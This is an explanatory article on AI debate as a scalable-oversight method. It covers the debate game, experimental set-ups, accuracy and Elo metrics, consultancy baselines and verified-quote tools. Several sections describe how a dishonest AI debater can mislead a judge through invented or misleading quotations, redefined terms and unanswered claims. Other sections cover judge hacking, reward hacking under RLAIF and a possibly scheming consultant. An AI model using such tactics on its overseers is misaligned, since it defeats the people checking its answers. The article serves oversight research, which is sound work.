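# Features of AI debate protocols meant to stop persuasive falsehoods from winning

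## What a debate is and how a false answer wins one

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable language model, reads the exchange and picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers now treat it as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can give accurate feedback to systems that know more or reason better than they do. The problem arises in practice because developers train chat models partly on human ratings, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a rater who cannot tell a true answer from a false one that sounds true will reward both.

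### The game

In the original game, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so one debater gains what the other loses. Developers would train a model by having it play many games against a copy of itself. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate.

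Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds better until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater looks for the weak point in the other's case, and together they lead the judge down a single line of argument to a claim simple enough to assess, without the judge surveying every fact about both places. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot evaluate a single professional move but can count the score when the game is over.

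The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, because a capable opponent will expose anything else. Irving and colleagues gave some theoretical support for the claim but left it to experiments to test whether it holds in any particular setting. Later designers added verified quotes, cross-examination and other features to try to make it hold where it might otherwise fail.

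### Two kinds of gap between judge and debaters

An experiment on debate needs a judge who is weaker than the debaters and a question whose answer the experimenters already know. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual approach, called sandwiching, which tests whether non-experts can reach the accuracy of experts by using the AI through some protocol. Researchers have either let the debaters read a text that the judge cannot (an information gap) or shown everyone the same material but used a judge who reasons less well (a capability gap).

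In 2018 existing AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues proposed starting with debaters who knew more than the judge instead of debaters who reasoned better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) turned this into the design that most later work copies. It took its questions from *QuALITY* (2021), a multiple-choice reading test on long texts. The test's makers gave each question to five annotators under a strict time limit and put the questions that most of them got wrong into a HARD subset, reasoning that a question anyone can answer by skimming does not require understanding the passage. Michael and colleagues used only hard questions about old science fiction stories, which averaged about 27,700 characters. For each question they kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that annotators had found most tempting.

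The debaters read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters write or quote. In this experiment a debater had 750 characters a turn, including at most 250 of quotation, so one round could reveal no more than about 1.8% of an average story. Because the stories are fiction and little known, the judge has almost nothing else to go on. In 91% of the debates the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the story from the judge, but used language models as debaters and both people and models as judges.

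Two papers study the capability gap between debaters and judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a strong model argued both sides of questions from existing tests in mathematics, logic and science. The judges were models, mostly weaker than the debater, and no text was hidden from them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of true and false statements, written for the study, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges were lay people or models that scored lower on public benchmarks. The human judges lacked knowledge as well as skill, so the study does not fully separate the two kinds of gap.

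A result from one set-up may not hold in the other. Khan and colleagues tried both, and debate helped only where they hid the text from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found much the same when they compared debate with a judge answering alone. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge without the story has to rely on the debaters, whereas a judge who sees everything can fall back on prior knowledge and ignore the debate. Debate also has more room to lower that judge's accuracy. A judge who starts by guessing at random can hardly do worse, but Claude Sonnet 4, one of the judges that Carro and colleagues tested, picked the true statement 85% of the time before reading any debate and 79% afterwards, though the drop could be chance (p = 0.068).

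The likely falsehoods also depend on whether the judge can see the text. When the text is hidden, a false case can rest on a made-up or missing fact, and a quotation can expose it. When everything is in the open, the error is more likely to be in a step of reasoning, and a quotation tool has no passage to match. A feature may therefore help a lot in the first setting and not at all in the second, so any claim that a feature works has to include the kind of gap between debaters and judge it was tested on.

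### Consultancy, the usual baseline

Experimenters test what the second debater contributes by removing it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions before deciding. They made the consultant defend the false answer half the time, and they doubled its length limits so that a round contained as much argument and quotation as a round of debate.

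Consultancy stands in for a bad case of RLHF, in which one system gives an answer and a person who cannot check it approves or disapproves. It also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. Such a judge has nobody else to point out what the consultant has left out. Michael and colleagues found that in about half of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

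Beating consultancy is a modest achievement. A judge who believes every consultant scores exactly 50%, because the experimenters had consultants argue for the false answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues say this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. They would count it as strong evidence for debate if it clearly beat a judge answering alone.

### One debate, followed through

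Suppose the hidden text is a long story about a harbour. The judge has the question "Did Ilse Brandt desert her post on the night the ship ran aground?" and two answers, yes and no. In the story, the harbourmaster sends Brandt home at eight and takes over the watch himself, so the true answer is no. The debater who holds that answer is called the honest debater, and its opponent is called the dishonest debater. The names refer only to the debaters' answers, not their intentions.

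The dishonest debater opens by writing that the harbour log shows Brandt leaving at eight without permission, but the story mentions no log. The judge cannot find that out, and if the honest debater denies the claim, the judge is left with two unsupported statements. Khan and colleagues give this as a limit on their own findings, because without evidence that the judge can verify, the dishonest debater could make up a whole alternative story. Verified quotes are meant to prevent this. Software matches each quotation word for word to the source and marks it for the judge, so an invented passage appears unmarked. On questions about the wider world, citations and web retrieval are meant to serve the same purpose.

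The dishonest debater now quotes something real. "I should never have left the tower," Brandt says the next morning, and the software marks the line as genuine. On the page she is talking about a job in another port that she gave up years before. The mark guarantees the words and nothing about their context, so the correction has to come from someone who has read the rest of the page. Cross-examination, a step in which one debater puts questions that the other must answer or challenges a specific claim, lets the honest debater ask which tower she means. It helps only if the honest debater spots the trick and knows what to show. In 46% of the wrongly judged human debates, Michael and colleagues found, the honest side had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. (That is a share of roughly two dozen debates, and one debate could count under several errors, so the percentages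 from this analysis are rough.)

The honest debater then quotes the harbourmaster: "Go home, Ilse, I have the watch." Its opponent accepts this and argues that anyone who leaves a post before the shift ends deserts it, with or without permission. Both debaters now describe the story accurately, but the dishonest one has changed the question by redefining "desert". If the protocol allows questions from the judge, the judge can ask both sides what "desert" means and whether the question's author could have intended the dishonest debater's definition.

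Designers can also make debaters commit to a position in advance. Irving and colleagues tested this in a game where two programs revealed pixels of a hidden handwritten digit to a judge. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, compared with 74.4% when the liar could adapt as it went. Carro and colleagues require each debater to keep to one coherent view of the general topic throughout the debate, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise use loose wording to drift towards the same position.

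In the same turn, the dishonest debater also claims that the ship's captain signalled the tower three times and got no reply. The honest debater uses its whole word limit to argue about the meaning of "desert", and the judge takes its silence about the signals as an admission. That inference is partly reasonable, because skilled opponents attack whatever they can, so a claim that survives is more likely to be true. The original debate design relies partly on this. But under a word limit, a debater can always make so many claims that at least one goes unanswered.

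Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to win by refuting a single point, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they drop. They also foresaw that a judge might still believe an emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown a different point to be misleading. A rebuttal round, in which debaters answer what has already been said, gives the honest side a chance to return to the captain's signals. Rules on speaking order and length determine who speaks last and how much each side can leave for the other to answer. Michael and colleagues attributed 21% of the wrong verdicts in debates partly to the honest debater not responding to the opponent.

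These corrections take time. If the judge had stopped after the quotation about the tower, the harbourmaster's words would never have appeared. The judges in that experiment could end a debate whenever they liked and received a small penalty for every extra round. A quarter of their wrong verdicts came after a single round, and another 8% came immediately after the judge changed sides, before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both cases.

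Using several judges is another safeguard, since one person's haste then counts for less. Irving and colleagues had proposed a majority vote for a related problem, in which a judge already believes the falsehood before the debate begins. A vote helps little when the judges share the same mistaken belief. A debater that learns to exploit such shared errors is judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right.

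### Debaters told to defend a falsehood

In the game that Irving and colleagues described, both debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In most experiments, researchers instead assign one debater a true answer and the other a false one, which makes wrong verdicts easy to count. Irving and colleagues did the same in their own test with digits. The dishonest debater in these studies is usually a model prompted to defend a specific answer.

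Assigning a debater the false answer is a fair test of whether a judge can withstand someone arguing competently for a falsehood. It is a weaker test of how a judge would fare against a model that chooses to deceive, because current models are bad at lying on request. RLHF trains them towards honesty, and Khan and colleagues found that a model given the false side would often concede. Rewording the prompts did not fix this on many standard tests. If the dishonest debater always concedes, the judge is perfectly accurate but the protocol is worthless. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by using QuALITY, where a long story offers plausible quotations for almost any answer, and they advise giving both debaters the same prompt without telling either that its answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues also warn that honesty training may have held back their dishonest debaters, and they suggest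 repeating the experiments on models without it.

Assigning sides also makes models argue for false answers on questions they would have got right. Kenton and colleagues separately examined cases in which the consultant defended the answer it would have given anyway. Its own choice was right in 71% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of task, so a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time argues for falsehoods far more often than it would by choice. But when the consultant chose a wrong answer itself, judges believed it more often than when it had been assigned one, probably because those questions were harder. Assigning answers therefore seems to overstate how often a model will argue for something false and understate how convincing it will be when it does. Even a model that defends its own mistake is not trying to deceive anyone, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate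 would work with a model that is.

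## How resistance to falsehood is measured

Experimenters who assign the answers know which debater is defending the false one, so they can measure the dishonest win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks the false answer. Most papers instead report judge accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge picks the true answer. If every debate has exactly one false side and the judge has to choose, the two figures add up to 100%.

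In a debate, subtracting the judge's accuracy from 100% gives the rate at which falsehoods win. This doesn't work in consultancy, because half the consultants are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge believes 90% of the honest consultants and 82% of the dishonest ones. The judge is right about 90% of the honest half and 18% of the dishonest half, or 54% overall. Subtracting 54% from 100% would suggest that falsehoods won 46% of the time, when the judge believed 82% of them. A far more suspicious judge, who believed 60% of the honest consultants and 52% of the dishonest ones, would also score 54%.

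A consultancy result therefore needs two numbers, one for honest consultants and one for dishonest ones. Khan and colleagues report both for their human judges, and most of the errors occurred with dishonest consultants. They also weight the two numbers equally when combining them. They assigned the consultant's side at random for each human judgement, so some judges met more dishonest consultants than others, and a pooled figure would have depended partly on chance.

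### Win rates and Elo ratings

Researchers also need to know how persuasive a debater is, whichever side it defends. Khan and colleagues define the win rate of debater D₁, who defends answer a₁ against D₂, over N questions:

ω₁ = (number of questions on which the judge picks a₁) / N

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so researchers swap the sides, run the debates again and average debater D₁'s two win rates. If the average is above one half, D₁ is more persuasive than D₂. This calculation does not require knowing which answers are true. A debater's win rate differs from the dishonest win rate because the former covers both sides.

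To compare many debaters at once, they convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If the two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected average win rate of D₁ is:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

In the Elo system, debaters with equal ratings each have a predicted win rate of 50%, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of drafting and revision. They then used least squares to find the ratings whose predicted win rates best matched the observed ones. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so they fixed one debater, an unassisted Claude 2.1, at zero.

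For resistance to falsehood, the useful step is to split each debater into two players. One has a correct rating, Eᶜ, earned when it defends true answers, and the other has an incorrect rating, Eᴵ, earned when it defends false ones. When D₁ has the true answer, its expected win rate is:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ᴵ − E₁ᶜ)/400))

If a debater argues against a copy of itself, this win rate is simply the judge's accuracy, and the gap between its two ratings follows from it:

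Eᶜ − Eᴵ = 400 × log₁₀(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

In Khan and colleagues' debates, language-model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%. At 76%, the honest debater's odds of winning are 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2 to one, which converts to a lead of about 200 Elo points. At 88%, the odds are about 7.3 to one, a lead of about 346 points. (These are conversions from accuracy; the paper fitted its own ratings to tournament results.) A rise from 76% to 88% adds 146 points, while a rise from 50% to 62% adds only 85. The later rise adds more because it halves the dishonest debater's wins, from 24% to 12%.

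The gap between the honest and dishonest debaters grows when the honest one argues better, but it also grows, undesirably, when the dishonest one argues worse, for instance by conceding. Khan and colleagues therefore advise developers to tune debaters for overall rating rather than judge accuracy, since a debater can earn a high overall rating only by being persuasive on both sides.

The order of the answers can also distort the count. Many language-model judges favour whichever answer appears in a certain position, and if the true answer is always there, the judge looks more accurate than it is. Khan and colleagues had their model judges decide each debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Kenton and colleagues found that randomising the order gave about the same mean accuracy with half as many judgements.

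### Accuracy plotted against debater skill

A single accuracy figure describes debaters of one skill level, but scalable oversight is supposed to keep working as systems improve. Khan and colleagues plot judge accuracy against the debaters' overall rating. They took the ratings from 291 questions and the accuracies from a separate set of 400, so that the same verdicts were not used for both. If accuracy rises with rating, extra skill helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one. Khan and colleagues found a clear rise, while Kenton and colleagues found a weaker trend on tasks with a text hidden from the judge and hardly any on tasks without one.

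Consultants have no opponent, so their skill is measured by how often judges believe them, averaged over true and false answers. If that average, w, is above 50%, the judge's accuracy cannot exceed 150% − w. The hypothetical consultant above averages 86%, so its judge could not have scored more than 64%. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy falls as consultants become more persuasive, but this ceiling makes some fall likely whatever the consultants argue. Debates between copies have no such ceiling, because the two copies' win rates always average 50%.

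A debater's rating also depends on who is judging. Khan and colleagues showed people debates by two weaker debaters that model judges had rated 139 points apart, and the human judges did about equally well with both. The slope may therefore differ between model and human judges, and neither slope is guaranteed to hold for debaters stronger than those in the plot.

### When the judge rules on a single answer

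In a proposer-critic debate, one model gives an answer, another assesses or argues against it, and the judge rules the answer right or wrong. The answers may not be split evenly between right and wrong, so accuracy can be very misleading. The judge can approve a right answer (a true positive, TP), approve a wrong one (a false positive, FP), reject a right one (a false negative, FN) or reject a wrong one (a true negative, TN).

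The nearest equivalent of the dishonest win rate is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge approves:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Macro-F1 combines both kinds of error. An F1 score for one verdict balances how often the judge is right when giving that verdict against how many of the relevant answers the judge catches. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, however many right and wrong answers there are:

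F1 for right answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Take two invented judges who each rule on 100 answers, of which 75 are right.

| | Judge who approves everything | Judge who checks |
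|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 75 of 75 | 60 of 75 |
| Wrong answers approved | 25 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 40% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 (by convention) | 0.38 |

A judge that offers no protection against falsehoods can have the same accuracy as one that does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses macro-F1 for this reason. The share of wrong answers varied between its tasks, and hearing one model defend its own answer made judges more likely to approve whatever it proposed. The paper also separates false positives, where the judge approves a wrong answer, from false negatives, where it rejects a right one. False positives do more harm in training because they teach the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while false negatives only withhold a reward.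 Where a critic helped the judges, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and the false negative rate barely changed.

The share of right answers changes during training as the model improves, so a judge who approves everything would seem to become more accurate without changing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where RLAIF means reinforcement learning with an AI judge in place of human raters, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) therefore track the Matthews correlation instead of accuracy. They treat a falling correlation as the sign of judge hacking, and in their run without a critic it fell while the model's reward rose. The correlation also detects when a critic learns to talk the judge out of right answers, which would look like an improvement if only the false positive rate were measured.

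### Confidence and changes of mind

A judge who is wrong with 55% confidence does less damage than one who is wrong with 95%, because a developer can send doubtful cases elsewhere. Calibration measures whether a judge's confidence matches its accuracy, so a well-calibrated judge is right on about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. Khan and colleagues asked human judges for a probability between 5% and 95%. In debates where judges could not ask questions, keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the test questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. The human judges were underconfident in debates. The model judges were overconfident, and GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% sure of a verdict that it reversed when the answers swapped places.

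The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability that an answer is true and the outcome (1 if it was true and 0 if not). Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. If half the answers are true, that judge is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate true answers from false ones. The Brier score reflects both this ability and how closely the judge's stated confidence matches how often the answers are true.

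None of these measures shows what the judge believed beforehand. In a before-and-after design, the judge answers once before reading the debate and again afterward. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that would have been missed if only the respectable-looking 79% had been measured. A net drop of six points might mean that the debate misled the judge on six questions in a hundred, or that it misled the judge on ten and corrected four. Only separate counts of answers that became wrong and answers that became right show how often a persuasive falsehood overturned a true belief.

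Asking human judges for an answer before the debate has a drawback, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it. Using different judges or questions for the no-debate score avoids this but makes the scores harder to compare. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% without debate and 88% with it, but the 60% came from a separate batch of 24 questions, because nobody could fairly judge the same story twice. Some of the 28-point gap may come from the choice of questions.

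### A benchmark for the incentive to be truthful

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target. They imagine a protocol in which an AI chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose sides on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this protocol would achieve judge accuracy above 90% without any oversight.

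Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more an AI earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for it. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. For the invented consultancy with 90% and 82%, treated as probabilities, the difference is about 0.09, so a consultant gains almost nothing by being honest. For the always-believing judge, both probabilities are 1, so the score is zero.

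When identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side is being tested, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and the score becomes the log odds of the true answer. This score is the Elo gap on a different scale, calculated from the judge's stated probabilities instead of a count of verdicts.

Logarithms become infinite when a judge gives a probability of zero, so Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on the Brier score for their experiments. As printed, the formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which is 2 for a perfect protocol and 0 for one that gives honesty no advantage. With yes-or-no verdicts, the score is a rescaling of the accuracy of a consultancy with assigned sides, so the 54% in the example becomes 0.16. It is no better than accuracy at showing how often the dishonest side succeeds. Its advantage is that it puts protocols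 with two AIs, one AI or none on a common scale. A judge who answers alone also gets a score, because an AI could still earn a reward for agreeing with what the judge already believes.

Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as debaters and consultants. Four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and four versions of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. The judge alone scored 1.24, and a judge who read one AI's argument without asking questions scored 1.23. To predict behaviour from these scores, they assume that an AI argues for the truth with probability e^s / (1 + e^s), where s is the score. This formula sets to 1 a parameter that controls how strongly the AI responds to reward. Using the average score for each protocol, the AI would argue for the truth about 80% of the time under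 debate and 58% under consultancy.

The experiment is small, and its problems are easy for current models. It also uses averages, so a protocol could score well even if it strongly rewarded lying on a few questions. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work also look at the worst scores, since a single successful deception may cause serious harm.

### Choosing a baseline

On those numbers, debate outperforms consultancy by more than one point and the unaided judge by less than 0.2 points. Both comparisons are accurate, but reporting only the first would make debate look far more useful.

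A judge working alone is an easier baseline to beat when the text is hidden from it than when nothing is hidden. Khan and colleagues found that model judges scored 48% alone without the stories. They ran this baseline partly to check whether the judges had seen the stories in training, since a judge that does well without the text probably has.

A judge who can read the text marks the upper limit. Khan and colleagues' best model judge reached 92.5% this way, while for people they borrowed a figure of 89% from the makers of the reading test. With both ends fixed, they calculate the performance gap recovered:

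(accuracy with the protocol − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy alone)

Debate recovered about 60% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. Such percentages depend heavily on those two values. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues reported recovering about 45% of a gap, but they measured the accuracy of the model being trained, not the judge's. The baseline was 72.6% and the upper limit 77.3%, so the recovered part was about two percentage points.

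Sudhir and colleagues accept that it is worth showing that debate beats consultancy with assigned sides, but say this baseline is too weak to help rank protocols or find the best one. The alternative is open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that this can work even with an AI that may be scheming, as long as developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

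Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, can be a misleading baseline that makes debate look worse at resisting falsehood than it is, because its score depends on how often the consultant happens to be right. On the tasks with a hidden text that Kenton and colleagues used in 2024, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 88% while approving every false answer. Their judges came close to this, and were about as convinced by the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In the matching version of debate, where one debater chose its answer and the other opposed it, judges followed the choice less often. They were somewhat less accurate when the choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy on those tasks was still higher with open consultancy.

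Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy as their main baseline because it removes the critic without forcing the consultant to defend an answer it rejects. On some coding tasks, they also gave judges two independent consultants to check whether debate won only because it used more computing, but debate still did better. The baseline's score can also depend on the judge's prompt. For one pair of models, debate beat consultancy by 14 points of macro-F1, but by only 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, because consultancy scored higher while debate scored about the same.

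A weak baseline can also make a single feature look more effective than it is. Suppose consultancy gives 54% accuracy, a plain debate 75%, and a debate with some new feature 76% (again, invented numbers). The full protocol beats consultancy by 22 points, but the feature adds only one of them. To measure a feature's effect, experimenters have to run the same debate with and without it, using the same questions, judges and length limits.

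## Verified quotes

Quote-matching tools let a judge who can't open the hidden story tell a copied line from an invented one.

### Matching a quotation to the source

Khan and colleagues tell debaters to put tags around every quotation. Software then checks whether the quoted words occur in the story as one unbroken run, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quotation verified or unverified. The software doesn't check words in ordinary quotation marks, and Khan and colleagues tell the judge to distrust these as well as unverified quotations. People judging on the study's website saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

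Debaters also see the labels, starting in the next round. The prompt warns them that they will lose credit for unverified quotations and repeated arguments, and that they can gain credit by showing that an opponent's quotation is misleading. An invented quotation is therefore unlikely to help the dishonest debater, because the judge sees it marked as unverified and the opponent can attack it.

Michael and colleagues' interface also listed all quotations so far in the order they appear in the story. This restored a little of the context that quoting removes, because a judge could see, for example, that a character's promise came after a betrayal.

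Exact matching can reject quotations over harmless copying errors. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes this problem with a similar tool at the AI company Anthropic, which used a fairly strict pattern match. Khan and colleagues' rule ignores punctuation, so a misplaced comma does not matter, but a quotation fails if it drops a word or uses an ellipsis to join two halves of a sentence. Ignoring punctuation also means that a debater could turn a character's question ("You sold it?") into a statement ("You sold it.") and still get the verified label.

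In one of the debates that Radhakrishnan published, a failed match would have led a judge who followed the instructions to throw out the strongest evidence for the true answer. The question is whether a man called Dan takes a creature called Blote in a flying carrier to a time-machine factory or to a prison, which is the correct answer. The honest debater's best evidence is a passage in which the carrier passes through a barred door, but the tool marked it unverified. The debater arguing for the factory had three verified quotations. Radhakrishnan does not explain why the match failed, though the passage fits the true answer so well that the debater seems more likely to have miscopied it than invented it.

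Such cases were rare in the larger study. Khan and colleagues read every wrong verdict by their human judges and attributed none of the errors in debates, and only 3% of those in consultancies, to the honest debater using unverified quotations. The debater in that test, GPT-4-Turbo, mostly quoted accurately. Weaker debaters used more quotations that did not appear in the story, so the problem probably depends on the model.

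### Whether the judge heeds the label

A label protects a judge only if the judge acts on it. Khan and colleagues tested whether their model judges did so by altering the labels in debates on 150 questions, for example by changing one side's quotations from verified to unverified. With their early prompts, the judge's accuracy barely changed, whichever side's labels they altered. The judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones.

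Khan and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to explain the labels in detail and to remind the judge, when reasoning before its answer, to consider whether verified quotations support each argument. After that, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotations were labeled unverified and low when the honest debater's were. The judge had begun to use the labels, but they still list belief in unverified quotations among the biases of model judges.

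The low score in the second case matters for the tool's design because a judge that follows the label will also follow it when it is wrong. The more strictly the judge follows labels, the more harm each failed match does. Accepting near matches would allow for honest copying mistakes, but it would also let through a one-word change that reverses a quotation's meaning, such as removing "not".

Human judges seem to need less prompting to rely on quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey partway through the study, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding.

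### Human debaters

The experiment by Michael and colleagues was the first to show a clear benefit from debate with verified quotes. They recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team. Judges picked the true answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

Dishonest debaters won 16% of the time, while dishonest consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. The ten-point difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy therefore understates how much harder it was to pass off a falsehood in a debate. Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because the debaters thought some questions were ambiguous or wrongly marked.

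When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is too close to show a difference. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and its dishonest consultants fooled the judge only 13% of the time, which left little for an opponent to correct. It was also poor at quoting. The two GPT-4 debaters together produced 127 characters of new quotation a round out of a possible 500, compared with 362 for the human pairs, and 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

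Michael and colleagues did not run the four conditions concurrently. They started the debates in February 2023, designed the consultancy baseline in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the pool of participants changed in the meantime. They checked the results with partial controls, but a result at p = 0.04 could lose significance if these differences had even a small effect.

Seeing more quotes did not lead judges to better verdicts. Human consultants quoted more per round than debaters and their sessions ran longer, so consultancies revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% for debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants need to offer a lot of evidence because judges don't trust their claims, whereas a claim in a debate becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it.

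An invented example illustrates how large that effect could be. Suppose a consultant can find a plausible supporting quotation for 95% of true answers and 80% of false ones. Reading one moves a judge from even odds to 95 to 80, or about 54% confidence that the answer is true. Suppose also that an opponent can find a damaging quotation against 70% of false answers but only 10% of true ones. If the opponent produces nothing, and the two searches are independent, the odds become (0.95 × 0.9) to (0.80 × 0.3), or about 3.6 to one, and the judge can be 78% confident. Most of the increase in confidence comes from the opponent's failure to produce a quotation. That increase depends on the opponent being good at searching, and in practice opponents often were not.

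Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to overlook less evidence and better consultants to hide more of it. They add that dishonest debaters would improve too, so the prediction for debate still needs testing. Overlooked evidence was a factor in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, and hidden evidence was a factor in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had said something false and been caught.

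### Model debaters, with and without quotations

GPT-4 had failed to show the benefit, but Khan and colleagues obtained it with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. They had the model draft each argument 16 times and kept the draft that a second model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, and consultants got 300 words so that transcripts were of similar length.

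Model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate and 54% with consultancy, while human judges reached 88% and 78%. Human results were similar in several earlier rounds of testing with different prompts, debaters and word limits. In those rounds, human judges scored between 86% and 92% on debates they read without taking part, and debate beat consultancy every time the two were compared.

These totals cover the whole protocol. To find out what quoting contributed, Khan and colleagues ran three versions with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. The experts could only write arguments in one version, only quote in another, and do both in the third.

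Removing quotations lowered the judge's accuracy in both debate and consultancy, which Khan and colleagues attribute to experts lying more easily when they argue for the false answer. Judges who saw only quotations were much more accurate than judges who saw quotations with arguments, so the debaters' own prose was helping the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway, because people find them more natural to read and real uses of language models involve prose.

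This is good evidence that quoting matters, but only a model judged these versions, so the size of the effect for people is unknown. The version without quotations also removed both the story's words and the labels, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from each. The experiment with altered labels partly addresses this by showing that a well-instructed judge uses the label when quotations are present.

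### An accurate quotation for a false answer

Verification stops a dishonest debater from inventing quotations, but not from choosing misleading ones. For example, in an invented story, a dealer called Roe is shown an old map, and the debate is about whether Roe believes it is genuine. The correct answer is no. The dishonest debater quotes Roe telling the seller, "I have never seen a finer map of the strait." The software finds the line in the story and marks it verified. A judge with no other evidence should lean towards yes.

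The honest debater then quotes a sentence from two pages later: "Roe had praised it only to keep the forger talking until the police came." The software verifies this quote too, so the labels don't help the judge choose between the two. The second quote settles the matter because it explains why Roe said the first, and nothing in the first casts doubt on it. If the honest debater had missed the second quote, the only verified evidence in the debate would have supported the false answer.

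The debate about Dan and Blote contains a real case of the same kind. The dishonest debater quotes Blote on arrival: "Ah, this must be the assembly area." Blote then admires the machines' "bar-type construction". The correct answer is a prison, so Blote is evidently looking at cell bars and mistaking them for time machines. The debater quotes him accurately but presents his mistake as a fact about the plot.

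The tool does not check where in the story a quote appears, either. In another debate that Radhakrishnan published, the honest debater quotes "Johnny laughed" and the question he asks next twice. The debater first says Johnny is laughing at a trick with family photographs, then at a trick played on some pirates. Both quotes are marked as verified, but unless the story repeats the line, at least one of the descriptions is wrong.

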